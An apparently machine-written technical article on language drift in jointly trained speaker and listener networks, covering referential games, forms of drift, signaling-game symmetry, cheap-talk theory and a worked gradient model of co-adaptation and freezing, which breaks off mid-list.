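# Co-adaptation between jointly trained speakers and listeners as a cause of language drift

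## Speakers, listeners and the drift of a shared language

Language drift occurs when further training moves an agent's use of a human language away from the way people use it. Much of the research on it concerns pairs of neural networks that each learn a language such as English from human text, then train together on a cooperative game in which one describes something and the other acts on the description. Their scores in the game go up, but their language may become ungrammatical or its words may come to stand for the wrong things. The usual explanation is co-adaptation, in which each network adapts to the other while little or nothing in the game training holds them to human usage.

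### The referential game

The standard setting is the referential game. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a review of research on agents that learn to communicate, traces the game to the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about signalling in 1969. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, built a version with about 10,000 synthetic pictures, in which two children called Mike and Jenny camp, sit by fires and run into bears. People had written around six captions for each picture. One round goes like this:

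1. The speaker sees two pictures and knows which of them is the target.
2. The speaker sends a sentence.
3. The listener sees the same two pictures, does not know which is the target, and picks one on the strength of the sentence.
4. A correct pick earns the pair a reward of 1, and a wrong pick earns −1.

This score is the task reward. It depends only on which picture was the target and which one the listener picked, not on the wording of the sentence.

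Other games have the same structure. In the translation game of Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, the speaker reads a French sentence and sends an English one, and the listener translates the English into German. The reward rises with the probability the listener assigns to the correct German translation. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, used a strategy game in which one agent issues orders such as "attack with dragon", another moves the units, and the reward depends on whether they win or lose. They call the speaker the instructor and the listener the executor, and other researchers use the terms sender and receiver.

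### From human text to task reward

Before they play, the agents learn the language from people, in a stage called pretraining. The speaker in the picture game learns to write captions by predicting each word of a human caption from the picture and the words before it. This is supervised learning, in which the data contain the right answer and training raises the probability the model gives that answer.

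Pretraining produces a speaker that writes true and fluent sentences, but the game requires more. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with human players on pairs of similar pictures. Players who received a randomly chosen true caption of the target found it 81% of the time, compared with 97% when a human speaker who could see both pictures chose the caption with both in mind. Each condition had only 50 rounds, so these figures are rough. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found the same gap in bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal?*, they trained models to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, and the resulting agents wrote fluent English but were too ready to compromise.

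So researchers train the agents further on the task reward. Ideally a person would play the listener, but Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that this takes a great many rounds and the results are hard to reproduce. Researchers therefore use a second network as the listener.

The speaker's half of this training is reinforcement learning. Nobody supplies a correct sentence for it to copy, so it has to try sentences and see how they do. The usual method is REINFORCE: draw a sentence at random from the speaker's own distribution, let the listener pick, and then make that sentence more probable if the reward was good and less probable if it was bad. In symbols, for a speaker with parameters $\theta_S$ that sends message $m$ when the target is $t$:

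$$\theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S + \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\log \pi_S(m\mid t)$$

Here $\pi_S(m\mid t)$ is the probability the speaker gives to the message, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward, so only messages that do better than expected gain probability. Some set-ups leave it out. Lewis and colleagues used a running average of past rewards as the baseline, and Lee and colleagues used a learned prediction.

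Training the listener is easier, because whoever runs the game knows which picture was the target. The listener learns by supervision, just as it would from a labelled dataset:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\log \pi_L(t\mid m)$$

Human captions appear in neither formula. The listener's update treats any sentence the speaker sends as a correct label for the target. If the speaker sends "Jenny is sitting" for a picture in which Jenny is standing, the listener becomes slightly more likely to pick that picture when it receives the sentence again, whether or not it guessed right this time.

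Lu and colleagues train the speaker without REINFORCE, by passing the gradient of the listener's error back through the message. The language still drifts without a countermeasure, so the cause cannot be specific to REINFORCE.

### Three forms of drift

Drift is judged against conventional meaning, which is what words mean to the people whose language the agents first learned from. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways that agents' language can depart from human use.

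Structural drift is the loss of grammar. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks "is cat?" instead of "is it a cat?". A person can still answer the question, and the shortened form omits only what the task did not need. In more extreme cases, a message may be one word repeated. Researchers detect structural drift by computing the probability of the messages under a language model trained on ordinary text.

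In semantic drift, words no longer fit what they describe. One speaker in the translation game called children "punks" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human English had "child", and Lee and colleagues found nothing in the training data that linked the two words. The listener still turned a garbled message about a "punk" on "a broken" into the correct German for a child sitting on a rock. A single wrong word could be an ordinary mistake, but this one recurred and the listener decoded it correctly, so its meaning had changed.

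Semantic drift can occur without bad grammar. Jacob and colleagues limited their instructor to the 500 orders that human players had written most often, but the jointly trained pairs still came to use some of those orders for the wrong actions.

The last form, pragmatic drift, is the hardest to detect. The message is fluent and true, so checking the text alone would not reveal that the trained partner reads it differently from a human. In one test round of the picture game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess, but the trained listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had settled on some narrower reading, perhaps that the hat was yellow or something about the brightness of the pixels. One correct pick is weak evidence for this, since a guess between two pictures succeeds half the time. They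 therefore measure pragmatic drift across rounds, as the success rate with the trained partner minus the success rate with human listeners. They regard it as the most severe of the three forms.

The labels vary a little between papers. Lee and colleagues use "syntactic" for structural drift. Lu and colleagues' third type is functional drift, in which the language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

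### Co-adaptation, and three claims to test

Joint training updates the speaker and listener in the same training run. This can lead to co-adaptation, in which each agent learns to suit the other's current behaviour while the other is learning too. If the listener is frozen, meaning its parameters are held fixed, the speaker still adapts to the listener's habits, but the listener cannot adapt to anything new the speaker comes up with.

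People co-adapt too. Lazaridou and colleagues compare their agents' behavior to the "conceptual pacts" psychologists have described, in which two people who repeatedly refer to the same object in conversation settle on a private way of describing it. Human partners then talk to other people, which pulls them back toward the common language, whereas a speaker and a listener that only play with each other have no wider community. Jacob and colleagues cite evidence that words survive better in larger populations and when people use them often.

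As an explanation of language drift, co-adaptation comes to three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The task reward does not distinguish between shared codes. If "punk" means child to both agents, they score as well as a pair that uses "child".
2. Joint updates do move a pair from one code to another.
3. Drift is smaller when one side cannot learn.

Jacob et al. and Lu et al. both define the reward as a function $R(o,a)$ of what the speaker observed and what the listener did, so it does not depend directly on the message. The reward therefore does not penalize drift in itself, but this alone does not cause drift. A pair that starts with good English already has a code that works, and could keep using it indefinitely if every alternative earned exactly the same reward.

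The claim about joint updates is therefore also needed, since it concerns the path that learning takes. Testing it requires analyzing the two update rules together or recording actual pairs as they train. The claim could be false even though the reward is the same whether or not the pair keeps to ordinary English. For instance, pretraining might leave the pair so close to ordinary English that the updates only reinforce it.

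The claim about freezing one side is a prediction about an intervention, so only an experiment can settle it. The experiment should freeze the listener and let the speaker keep learning, because a frozen speaker's wording cannot change. However, a frozen listener that learned from human captions also continues to reward human usage, so less drift might come from the end of mutual adjustment or from a fixed standard of English.

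The main competing explanation is that reward training causes drift by itself, even with one learner and no partner. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) offers a proof that such training at least permits drift without limit. This explanation is compatible with all three claims, because co-adaptation could cause drift in pairs while something more general causes it in single models, and probably contributes in pairs too.

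### Where the diagnosis comes from

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers came to see co-adaptation as a cause of drift in agents that start with a human language. Lewis and colleagues gave the earliest version of this explanation in a remark about method. They trained one negotiating agent against a frozen copy of their imitation model because, they wrote, updating both "led to divergence from human language". They gave no measurements for that comparison. As a second precaution, they made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

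Lee and colleagues then measured drift directly in 2019, in two pretrained translators under joint training. They attributed it mainly to the reward, arguing that drift is to be expected when training optimises for something non-linguistic. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues emphasised the pairing, writing that speaker and listener co-adapt because they learn together. Lu and colleagues used both ideas, writing that the agents have "no incentive to preserve the initial language structure" and that co-adaptation follows. Later that year, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, attributed drift to the pairing of an agent with a simulated user that may evolve alongside it.

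Since then, papers have mostly repeated this diagnosis by citing earlier work. Brandizzi's review attributes pragmatic drift to co-adaptation, citing Lazaridou and colleagues. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) took the diagnosis as background when they decided to freeze the listener in their experiments, though they cautioned that a speaker can still exploit statistical oddities in a frozen listener. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) draws a general lesson about agents trained together from the 2019 translation result. These restatements rely on a few older experiments, most of which used recurrent networks far smaller than current language models, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

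Two people named Lewis appear in this literature. David Lewis was the philosopher whose 1969 work introduced the signaling game used in this field, which many papers call the Lewis game. Mike Lewis is the AI researcher who led the 2017 negotiation study and co-wrote the Jacob, Lewis and Andreas paper, which analyses David Lewis's game.

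## Why every shared code earns the same reward

The task reward ignores wording because the speaker and listener face a coordination problem, a situation in which people care far more about their actions fitting together than about which actions they choose. If a phone call drops, for example, both people want the connection back, and it hardly matters which of them rings as long as the other waits. Philosophers and economists studied such problems long before anyone trained agents this way. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis used them to explain how a language can rest on convention when its speakers never met to agree on one. The philosopher W. V. Quine had objected that people would already have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis counts the choice of a language as a coordination problem because a person does best to speak English among English speakers and Welsh among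 Welsh speakers, and in the long run it matters comparatively little which.

### The game and its payoff

The signaling game is a coordination problem between one speaker and one listener. In the version that Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, analyses, it has these parts:

- There are $n$ states of the world, and state $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$. Only the speaker sees the state.
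- The speaker sends one of $k$ signals. (Huttegger takes $k=n$, but a vocabulary usually has words to spare.)
- The listener sees the signal and chooses one of $n$ acts. Each state has exactly one right act.
- Both players receive 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In the picture game, the state is the target, the signal is a sentence, and the act is the listener's pick. A wrong pick earns a reward of −1, but this only changes the scale of the rewards.

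Write the speaker's strategy as a matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of sending signal $j$ in state $i$, and the listener's as a matrix $Q$, where $Q_{ja}$ is the probability of choosing act $a$ on receiving signal $j$. In state $i$ the pair succeeds if the speaker sends some signal $j$ and the listener answers it with act $i$. Adding up over signals, then averaging over states, gives the expected payoff:

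$$U(P,Q)=\sum_i p_i\sum_j P_{ij}Q_{ji}=\sum_i p_i\,(PQ)_{ii}$$

The entry of $PQ$ in row $i$ and column $a$ is the probability that state $i$ leads to act $a$, summed over all signals. If some wrong acts are worse than others, the payoff becomes $\sum_{i,a}p_i\,(PQ)_{ia}R(i,a)$, where $R(i,a)$ is the reward for act $a$ in state $i$. Jacob and colleagues give this expected reward for their two agents. It still depends on the strategies only through $PQ$.

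### Relabeling the signals

Suppose the pair shuffles its vocabulary, so that each word takes over the job of some other word. A permutation matrix $\Pi$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else, describes the shuffle. The speaker's new matrix is $P\Pi$, with the columns in a new order, and the listener's is $\Pi^{\top}Q$, with the rows reordered to match. A permutation matrix times its transpose is the identity, so

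$$(P\Pi)(\Pi^{\top}Q)=P(\Pi\Pi^{\top})Q=PQ$$

and the payoff is exactly what it was. This holds for any state probabilities and any reward table. It also holds for clumsy strategies as well as perfect ones, so a pair with mediocre English earns the same as a pair with the equivalent mediocre code in scrambled words.

The result also holds for the other games. In the translation game, the reward rises with the listener's probability for the correct German sentence, so the payoff is a sum of terms $p_iP_{ij}f(Q_{ji})$ for some increasing function $f$. Relabeling only changes the order of the sum over $j$. In the picture game, both agents see both pictures, so the proof applies separately to each pair of pictures. The agents could use a different shuffle for every pair without changing the reward, as long as both used the same shuffle for a given pair. "Mike has a hat" could then point to the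 yellow hat in one round and to the brighter picture in another. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) derives a loss from which an information-theoretic form of the symmetry follows.

The smallest case has two states. In the example from Jacob and colleagues, the speaker sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and the listener should push a red button for the triangle and a blue one for the square. The signals are "push red" and "push blue". If both agents follow English, $P$ and $Q$ are both the identity matrix and the payoff is 1. If only the speaker swaps the two phrases, the listener always pushes the wrong button and the payoff is 0. If the listener swaps them too, it always pushes the right button and the payoff is 1 again.

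Each player has four strategies that involve no randomness, and Huttegger tabulates the payoffs for all sixteen combinations. In terms of the buttons they are:

| Speaker | Listener does as told | Listener does the opposite | Listener always pushes red | Listener always pushes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right button | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Names the wrong button | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always sends "push red" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
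| Always sends "push blue" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

### How many codes there are

The two combinations that earn 1 are signaling systems, meaning that every state has its own signal and the listener always decodes it correctly. With as many signals as states, each one-to-one assignment of signals to states gives one signaling system, because the listener's mapping has to be the inverse of the speaker's. So $n$ states have $n!$ signaling systems, which is 2 for two states, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten.

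The count grows much faster when there are more words than states. With $k$ signals for $n$ states, the speaker has $k(k-1)\cdots(k-n+1)$ one-to-one codes. For two states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that comes to 10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000. English usually has more than one acceptable word for a state, but even with ten for each, only 100 of these codes would count as English, or about one in a million. Most agents in drift experiments send whole sentences rather than single words, which allows many more codes.

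That fraction is not the probability of drift, because a pretrained speaker and listener start at or near English, and the other 99,989,900 codes matter only if training can reach them.

### What the payoff does protect

Pooling, the use of one signal for several states, usually lowers the best possible payoff. A listener that receives such a signal does best by choosing the act for the most likely of those states, so the best possible payoff with a speaker $P$ is $\sum_j\max_i p_iP_{ij}$. With three equally likely states and one word for two of them, a pair can score at most ⅔. The loss can be small if one state is much more likely than the others. If the triangle came up 90% of the time, a listener that ignored every message and always pushed red would score 0.9.

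Pooling can still be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing alone, as in the four cells at the bottom right of the table. If the speaker always sends "push red", the listener learns nothing from the message and may as well push the same button every time. If the listener always pushes the same button, the speaker has no reason to vary its message. The equilibrium is weak because neither player would lose by changing alone either.

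How much pooling lowers the reward also depends on the game. If two states call for the same act, a pair can merge them without lowering the reward. If no round of the picture game ever made the listener choose between Mike and Jenny, the speaker could call both children Mike without losing a point. The reward therefore preserves the distinctions that affect the score, under any labels, and does nothing to preserve the rest of the language. This fits the structural drift in which an agent drops the small words of a question and keeps "cat".

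### Why many codes do not by themselves cause drift

A signaling system that uses every signal is a strict equilibrium, in which a player that changes alone does worse. Suppose the listener decodes all $n$ words correctly and the speaker changes its word for state $i$. Every other word already stands for another state, so the listener now gets state $i$ wrong and the pair loses $p_i$. The loss is the same if the listener changes its reading of the word for state $i$. Huttegger shows the converse, that every strict equilibrium is a signaling system when there are as many signals as states and the strategies are deterministic.

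This is an argument against drift. If a pair starts in English, the first agent to depart from it earns less, and a lone swap can earn nothing, as the two zeros in the table show. This protection is weaker for rare words than for common ones, because misnaming a state that comes up once in a hundred rounds lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

It also depends on every signal being in use, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words for a handful of states is nowhere near that. One idle word is enough to remove it. Say the speaker uses "red" for the triangle and "blue" for the square, and never uses "green". The pair can then exchange the meanings of "red" and "blue" in six moves, with only one agent changing at a time:

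1. The listener starts to read "green" as triangle. The speaker never sends it, so nothing is lost.
2. The speaker switches from "red" to "green" for the triangle, and the listener understands.
3. "Red" is now idle, and the listener starts to read it as square.
4. The speaker switches from "blue" to "red" for the square.
5. "Blue" is now idle, and the listener starts to read it as triangle.
6. The speaker switches from "green" to "blue" for the triangle.

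The payoff is 1 after every move. Since a pair can exchange any two words in this way, one spare word is enough to get from any signaling system to any other without lowering the payoff. This shows only what the payoff allows, because neural networks do not change one word at a time, and a pretrained listener begins with some interpretation of every word in the human text it was trained on. The payoff neither encourages nor discourages these changes, so whether a pair leaves English depends on how the agents learn.

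Philosophers had already noticed this gap, which Huttegger, borrowing a phrase from Brian Skyrms, calls the "curse of symmetry". If every signaling system does the same job, why would players settle on one, and why would they not switch later? Lewis thought that players keep a system because each knows the game and knows that the other is rational, and that they start with whichever system is salient, meaning that it stands out. His example of salience is a scarecrow planted up to its chest in quicksand to warn the next traveler. Huttegger replies that the scarecrow warns only someone who already takes it to stand for a person, and that if one system did stand out to the players, the structure of the game should reflect it.

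Pretrained agents start with English because their parameters already encode it. Their payoffs don't depend on this starting point, so English earns them no more during training than any other code they share.

### What economists add to make meaning count

Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, which is true of everything the speaker sends in these games. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) defines the meaning in use of such a message as just the information it conveys and the action it leads to. Meidinger (2018), in *Cooperation and evolution of meaning in senders-receivers games*, observes that whether players already share a language plainly matters in practice, but that traditional game theory treats it as irrelevant because it changes neither the payoffs nor the possible signals. Theorists who wanted prior meaning to matter have had to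 add it to their models explicitly.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982, and *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) restates it. The sender knows a number $t$ between 0 and 1, the receiver chooses an action $a$, and the sender would like a somewhat higher action than the receiver would. Because of this conflict of interest, the sender can no longer communicate everything. Take a common case in which all values of $t$ are equally likely, each player loses the square of the distance between $a$ and its own ideal, and the sender's ideal is $t+0.1$. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender sends one message when $t$ is below 0.3 and another when it is above 0.3, and the receiver answers with 0.15 or 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because a sender with $t=0.3$ would like 0.4, which is halfway between the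 two actions, and so is indifferent between the messages.

The two messages can be "low" and "high", or "high" and "low", or any other two words. Gordon and colleagues call this message indeterminacy. Given any equilibrium, changing the use and the reading of the messages together produces another. They don't see this as much of a problem, since a white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw and the two audiences still pick out the same houses. Economists mostly want to predict how actions depend on what the sender knows, so they can often ignore which words are used, but language drift is a problem with the words themselves.

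Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, keeps the payoffs the same and adds a rule for how the listener reasons. He assumes that the players share a language, so the listener understands the literal meaning of even an unexpected message. He calls a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium a neologism. A neologism is credible if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly the ones it truthfully describes. The listener should then believe it, because no sender has a strategic reason to use it to mislead. An equilibrium fails Farrell's test if some sender would abandon it to send a credible neologism.

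The test rules out the pooling equilibrium, in which the speaker always sends "push red" and the listener always pushes red. If the speaker then sends "push blue", the listener should believe it, because only a speaker that sees the square would gain from being believed. But the test does not rule out the reversed code, since messages already in use take their meaning from that use. The pair already earns 1 in both states, so no speaker could gain from a neologism, however clear its literal meaning.

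People seem to reason somewhat as Farrell supposes. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games*, found that laboratory subjects were more likely to play a fully revealing equilibrium that passes the test, and that receivers understood why a sender might depart from an equilibrium. The test is hard to use as a general theory because some games have no equilibrium that passes it, including the quadratic version of Crawford and Sobel's model (see the survey *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty*).

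*Language, meaning and games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) gives players a preference for honesty. Two players each announce the action they intend to take, rather than something they privately know, and then choose $c$ or $d$. Both earn 9 if they both choose $c$ and 7 if they both choose $d$. If they differ, the one who chose $c$ gets 0 and the other gets 8. A common language fixes which actions each message permits, and players prefer not to break their word, for example by saying "I will play c" and then playing $d$. This preference only breaks ties between options with exactly the same material payoff. Ordinary cheap talk is the special case in which every message permits every action.

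With that small change, and a language that has both a precise message for each action and a noncommittal one, the only stable outcome in a large evolving population is the efficient one, where everybody plays $c$. But people may still not speak honestly. Demichelis and Weibull describe two friends who both say "let us meet at the bad restaurant" while each understands that the other is going to the good one. If one of them named the good restaurant instead, the other would be confused and go to the bad one. This is the reversed code again, and it is an equilibrium even among people who prefer honesty.

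The same thing happens if the idea is carried over to the signaling game. Let $h_{ij}$ be 0 if signal $j$ conventionally means state $i$ and 1 if it does not, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the honesty cost:

$$U_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\sum_i p_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,(Q_{ji}-\varepsilon h_{ij})$$

The table $h$ does not change when the pair relabels its words, so the relabeling proof no longer works. A pair that uses English earns 1, and a pair that uses the reversed code earns $1-\varepsilon$. But if the speaker switches back to English while the listener keeps the reversed code, the speaker earns 0. The reversed code therefore remains an equilibrium unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 1, the full reward for a right answer.

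The honesty cost is much more effective in the other direction, at keeping the speaker from leaving English. On the six-move route out of English, the speaker's first switch, from "red" to "green", used to leave its reward unchanged. With the honesty cost, the switch lowers its reward by $\varepsilon$ every time the triangle comes up, so even a small $\varepsilon$ gives the speaker a reason not to switch.

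Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, a comment on Demichelis and Weibull, argues that their result comes from using the preference for honesty only to break ties, and has little to do with honesty itself. In his example, the players could earn 3 each but are stuck in a stable pattern that earns them 1.75 on average. Subtracting a small honesty cost from the payoff changes how often they send each message but leaves the pattern stable. A tie-breaking dislike of lying would get them out of it, but so would a tie-breaking dislike of a word that is slightly harder to pronounce. An agent trained on a single number has no second preference to break ties with, so an honesty term in its reward would work like the subtracted cost.

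Gordon and colleagues restrict the strategies directly. They assume that the messages come in an order that both players know, such as "low" before "high", and forbid any strategy that violates that order. In their two-state example, this removes the reversed code for both players and shrinks the payoff table from four by four to three by three. Pooling is still possible, so they then remove any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Only the conventional code is left, because the rules had already forbidden the reversed one.

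A task reward of the form $R(o,a)$ includes none of these additions. It doesn't penalize dishonesty, the listener's update doesn't depend on a message's literal meaning, and the networks can attach any word to any state. The closest equivalent in the drift experiments is a supplement to the reward, such as the supervised updates on human dialogue that Mike Lewis's group mixed into its negotiation training. These updates raise the probability of the words people used, however the listener currently interprets them, so they act much like $\varepsilon$. If the arithmetic above is a fair guide, mixing in a small share of them might keep a pair using English from the start but would be a poor way to restore English once the pair had swapped its words.

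## How joint learning can carry a pair away from convention

The payoff allows a pair to keep English or abandon it, so the outcome depends on the learning rule. Jacob and colleagues worked out the outcome for the game with a triangle, a square and two buttons, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### One number for each agent

Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker uses the conventional phrase, which is "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square. Let $l$ be the probability that the listener does what the phrase conventionally means. Each agent has only one parameter, which covers both phrases. A pair with $s=l=1$ uses English, and a pair with $s=l=0$ uses the reversed code.

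The listener pushes the right button if both agents follow convention or if both go against it. The expected reward is therefore

$$U(s,l)=sl+(1-s)(1-l)=\tfrac12+2\left(s-\tfrac12\right)\left(l-\tfrac12\right)$$

The right-hand form shows that the pair beats chance whenever $s$ and $l$ are on the same side of ½, whichever side that is.

Both agents learn by gradient ascent, meaning that each keeps adjusting its parameter in the direction that raises the reward, and faster where the reward rises more steeply. With very small steps, this becomes a pair of differential equations:

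$$\frac{ds}{dt}=l-\tfrac12\qquad\qquad\frac{dl}{dt}=s-\tfrac12$$

(The slopes of $U$ are twice as large. Jacob and colleagues' formula for the reward has an extra factor of ½, which only changes the unit of time.)

Each agent's equation contains only the other agent's parameter, so the model isolates co-adaptation. The speaker moves toward English if the listener reads the phrases conventionally more than half the time, however badly the speaker currently uses them.

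### Where the pair ends up

Write $u=s-\frac12$ and $v=l-\frac12$ for how far each agent is from chance. Then $du/dt=v$ and $dv/dt=u$, and adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\frac{d(u+v)}{dt}=u+v\qquad\qquad\frac{d(u-v)}{dt}=-(u-v)$$

The solutions are

$$u+v=(u_0+v_0)\,e^{t}\qquad\qquad u-v=(u_0-v_0)\,e^{-t}$$

where $u_0$ and $v_0$ are the starting values. The difference between the agents dies away, while their combined lean grows exponentially in whichever direction it started. The pair therefore ends in the reversed code exactly when $u_0+v_0$ is negative, which is the same as $s+l<1$ at the start. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the formulas hold only until one agent reaches an end of the range. That agent then stays put and the other follows it there. If $s+l$ is exactly 1, both agents settle at ½, but the slightest nudge would send them off toward one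 code or the other.

If both agents start above ½, each pushes the other up and they settle on English. If both start below ½, they settle on the reversed code. If they start on opposite sides, each moves toward ½, and the one that started closer to ½, which has the weaker habit, crosses first. From then on both are on the same side and reinforce each other.

If the listener's starting value is drawn uniformly between ½ and 1, and the speaker's between 0 and 1, a quarter of pairs end in the reversed code, even though every listener starts on the English side.

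### A worked case, with and without freezing

Take a speaker that starts at $s=0.3$ and a listener that starts at $l=0.6$. Their sum is 0.9, so they should end in the reversed code. Here $u_0=-0.2$ and $v_0=0.1$, and the listener's distance from chance is

$$v(t)=\tfrac12\left(0.3\,e^{-t}-0.1\,e^{t}\right)$$

This reaches zero when $e^{2t}=3$, at $t=\frac12\ln 3\approx0.55$. The speaker has improved until then, because the listener was still above ½, on the English side, but only to 0.327. Once the listener drops below ½, the speaker starts to fall. The speaker reaches 0 at about $t=2.27$, and the listener reaches 0 at about $t=2.33$.

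Freezing one agent removes one of the two equations, and the other agent moves at a constant speed:

| Who learns | Speaker ends at | Listener ends at | Time taken | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Speaker only (listener frozen at 0.6) | 1 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Listener only (speaker frozen at 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |

The pair starts with a reward of 0.46, slightly worse than pushing buttons at random. Joint learning raises the reward to a perfect score, but the pair ends up using the wrong language. When the listener is frozen, the speaker learns perfect English, but the reward never exceeds 0.6 because the listener still misreads four phrases in ten.

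Freezing the speaker doesn't prevent drift. The listener falls below chance at $t=0.5$, slightly sooner than under joint learning, because the frozen speaker doesn't improve in the meantime. If the speaker instead started at 0.6 and the listener at 0.3, freezing the speaker would bring the listener to English, and freezing the listener would push the speaker into the reversed code.

In this model, freezing an agent helps if that agent is on the English side of ½, and otherwise makes the wrong code permanent. The prediction that drift is smaller when one side cannot learn therefore holds only in the first case. An experiment that freezes one side also needs to report how well that side knew the language.

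Freezing is also the extreme case of slow learning. Jacob and colleagues give both agents the same step size. If the speaker instead learns at speed $a$ and the listener at speed $b$, the same method shows that $\sqrt{b}\,u+\sqrt{a}\,v$ is the quantity that grows, and the pair ends in the reversed code when it starts negative. Slowing the listener reduces the weight on the speaker's bad habits. In the worked case, the pair ends in English if the listener learns at less than a quarter of the speaker's speed. Unlike a frozen listener, a slow one eventually learns to read every phrase correctly, so the reward also reaches 1. Slowing the listener may therefore be better than freezing it, at least where the listener starts with better English than the speaker.

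### One listener shared by two speakers

Jacob and colleagues' other theorem concerns a listener that serves two speakers with opposed tasks. In one task, the triangle calls for the red button and the square for the blue one. In the other, the buttons are reversed. "Push red" means the same thing in both tasks, so an English speaker in the reversed task would send "push blue" for the triangle.

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two speakers send "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square. For the speaker with the original task, English is $s_1=1$. For the speaker with the reversed task, it is $s_2=0$. The two rewards add up to

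$$1+2\,(s_1-s_2)\left(l-\tfrac12\right)$$

and gradient ascent, in the time unit Jacob and colleagues use here, gives

$$\frac{ds_1}{dt}=\tfrac12\,v\qquad\frac{ds_2}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,v\qquad\frac{dl}{dt}=\tfrac12\,(s_1-s_2)$$

The listener responds only to the difference between the speakers. If they start alike, this difference is zero and their influence on the listener cancels, whatever value they share. The difference then grows at rate $v$, so the second derivative of $v$ is $v/2$ and the solution is

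$$v(t)=v_0\cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The hyperbolic cosine starts at 1 and only increases, so a listener that starts above ½ moves steadily up to 1. The speakers' starting value doesn't appear in the formula. Starting both speakers at 0.3 and the listener at 0.6 led to the reversed code before. Now the speaker with the original task rises to 1, the other falls to 0, and all three end up using English.

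Translating the starting values into English usage makes this less surprising. A speaker with $s_1=0.3$ uses the conventional phrase 30% of the time, while a speaker with $s_2=0.3$ uses it 70% of the time because its task is reversed. When the two speakers start at the same value, their rates of conventional use therefore average 50%, and the listener's own lean determines the outcome.

The protection disappears if both speakers start with bad English. Let $s_1=0.3$ and $s_2=0.7$, so that each uses the conventional phrase 30% of the time. The difference $s_1-s_2$ then starts at −0.4, the listener falls below ½ at about $t=0.52$, and all three end in the reversed code. If the speakers start alike but the listener starts below ½, the formula takes the listener to 0, so the theorem guarantees only that the listener keeps whichever reading it leaned toward at the start.

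One can easily make the speakers start alike by copying the same pretrained speaker for each task, as Jacob and colleagues did in their strategy game. But few pairs of real tasks are exactly opposed. Most share some right answers, so the cancellation would be partial.

### What the model leaves out

Jacob and colleagues point out that a single parameter per agent builds in the assumption that different signals should lead to different behavior. The speaker cannot use "push red" for everything, so ordinary pooling can't arise. The two phrases also have to drift together, although a real agent might keep one and lose the other.

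Some of the other simplifications matter less. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which slows learning when an agent is nearly certain. This would change the timing, but the boundary between the two outcomes would still be $s+l=1$ as long as both agents learn by the same rule. Real training also estimates the gradient from sampled rounds, and the resulting noise could push a pair that starts near the boundary to either side of it.

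A bigger problem is that a pair can drift in this model only if one agent starts below ½, meaning it goes against convention more often than it follows it. An agent pretrained on human captions should be well above that for any common word. A competent pair would therefore never drift, and joint training would improve its English. The model might apply to rare words or to words that pretraining got wrong, but it can't by itself explain why two decent translators would stop calling children "children".

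### Spare words

With more words than states, there is another way out of English. The six-move exchange of "red" and "blue" through an unused "green" showed that the payoff allows it. Whether learning would take that path depends on the gradients. In the notation of the general payoff formula, with $P$ for the speaker's strategy and $Q$ for the listener's, these are

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial P_{ij}}=p_i\,Q_{ji}\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial U}{\partial Q_{ji}}=p_i\,P_{ij}$$

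If the speaker never sends a word, $P_{ij}$ is zero for every state and the listener's gradient for that word is zero. The game then does nothing to preserve the word's ordinary reading, or to restore it if something else changes it. The speaker's gradient is largest for whichever word the listener decodes most reliably, so if the reading of an unused word shifts far enough, the gradient favors using it.

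Joint learning can work against convention. Suppose the triangle comes up half the time, the speaker always calls it "red", and the listener decodes "red" correctly with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the listener's reading of the unused word "green" has shifted, so that it would take "green" to mean the triangle with probability 0.95. The speaker would then be understood more often if it switched to "green".

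- If the listener is frozen, "green" earns more than "red" and always will, so the speaker ends up using it exclusively.
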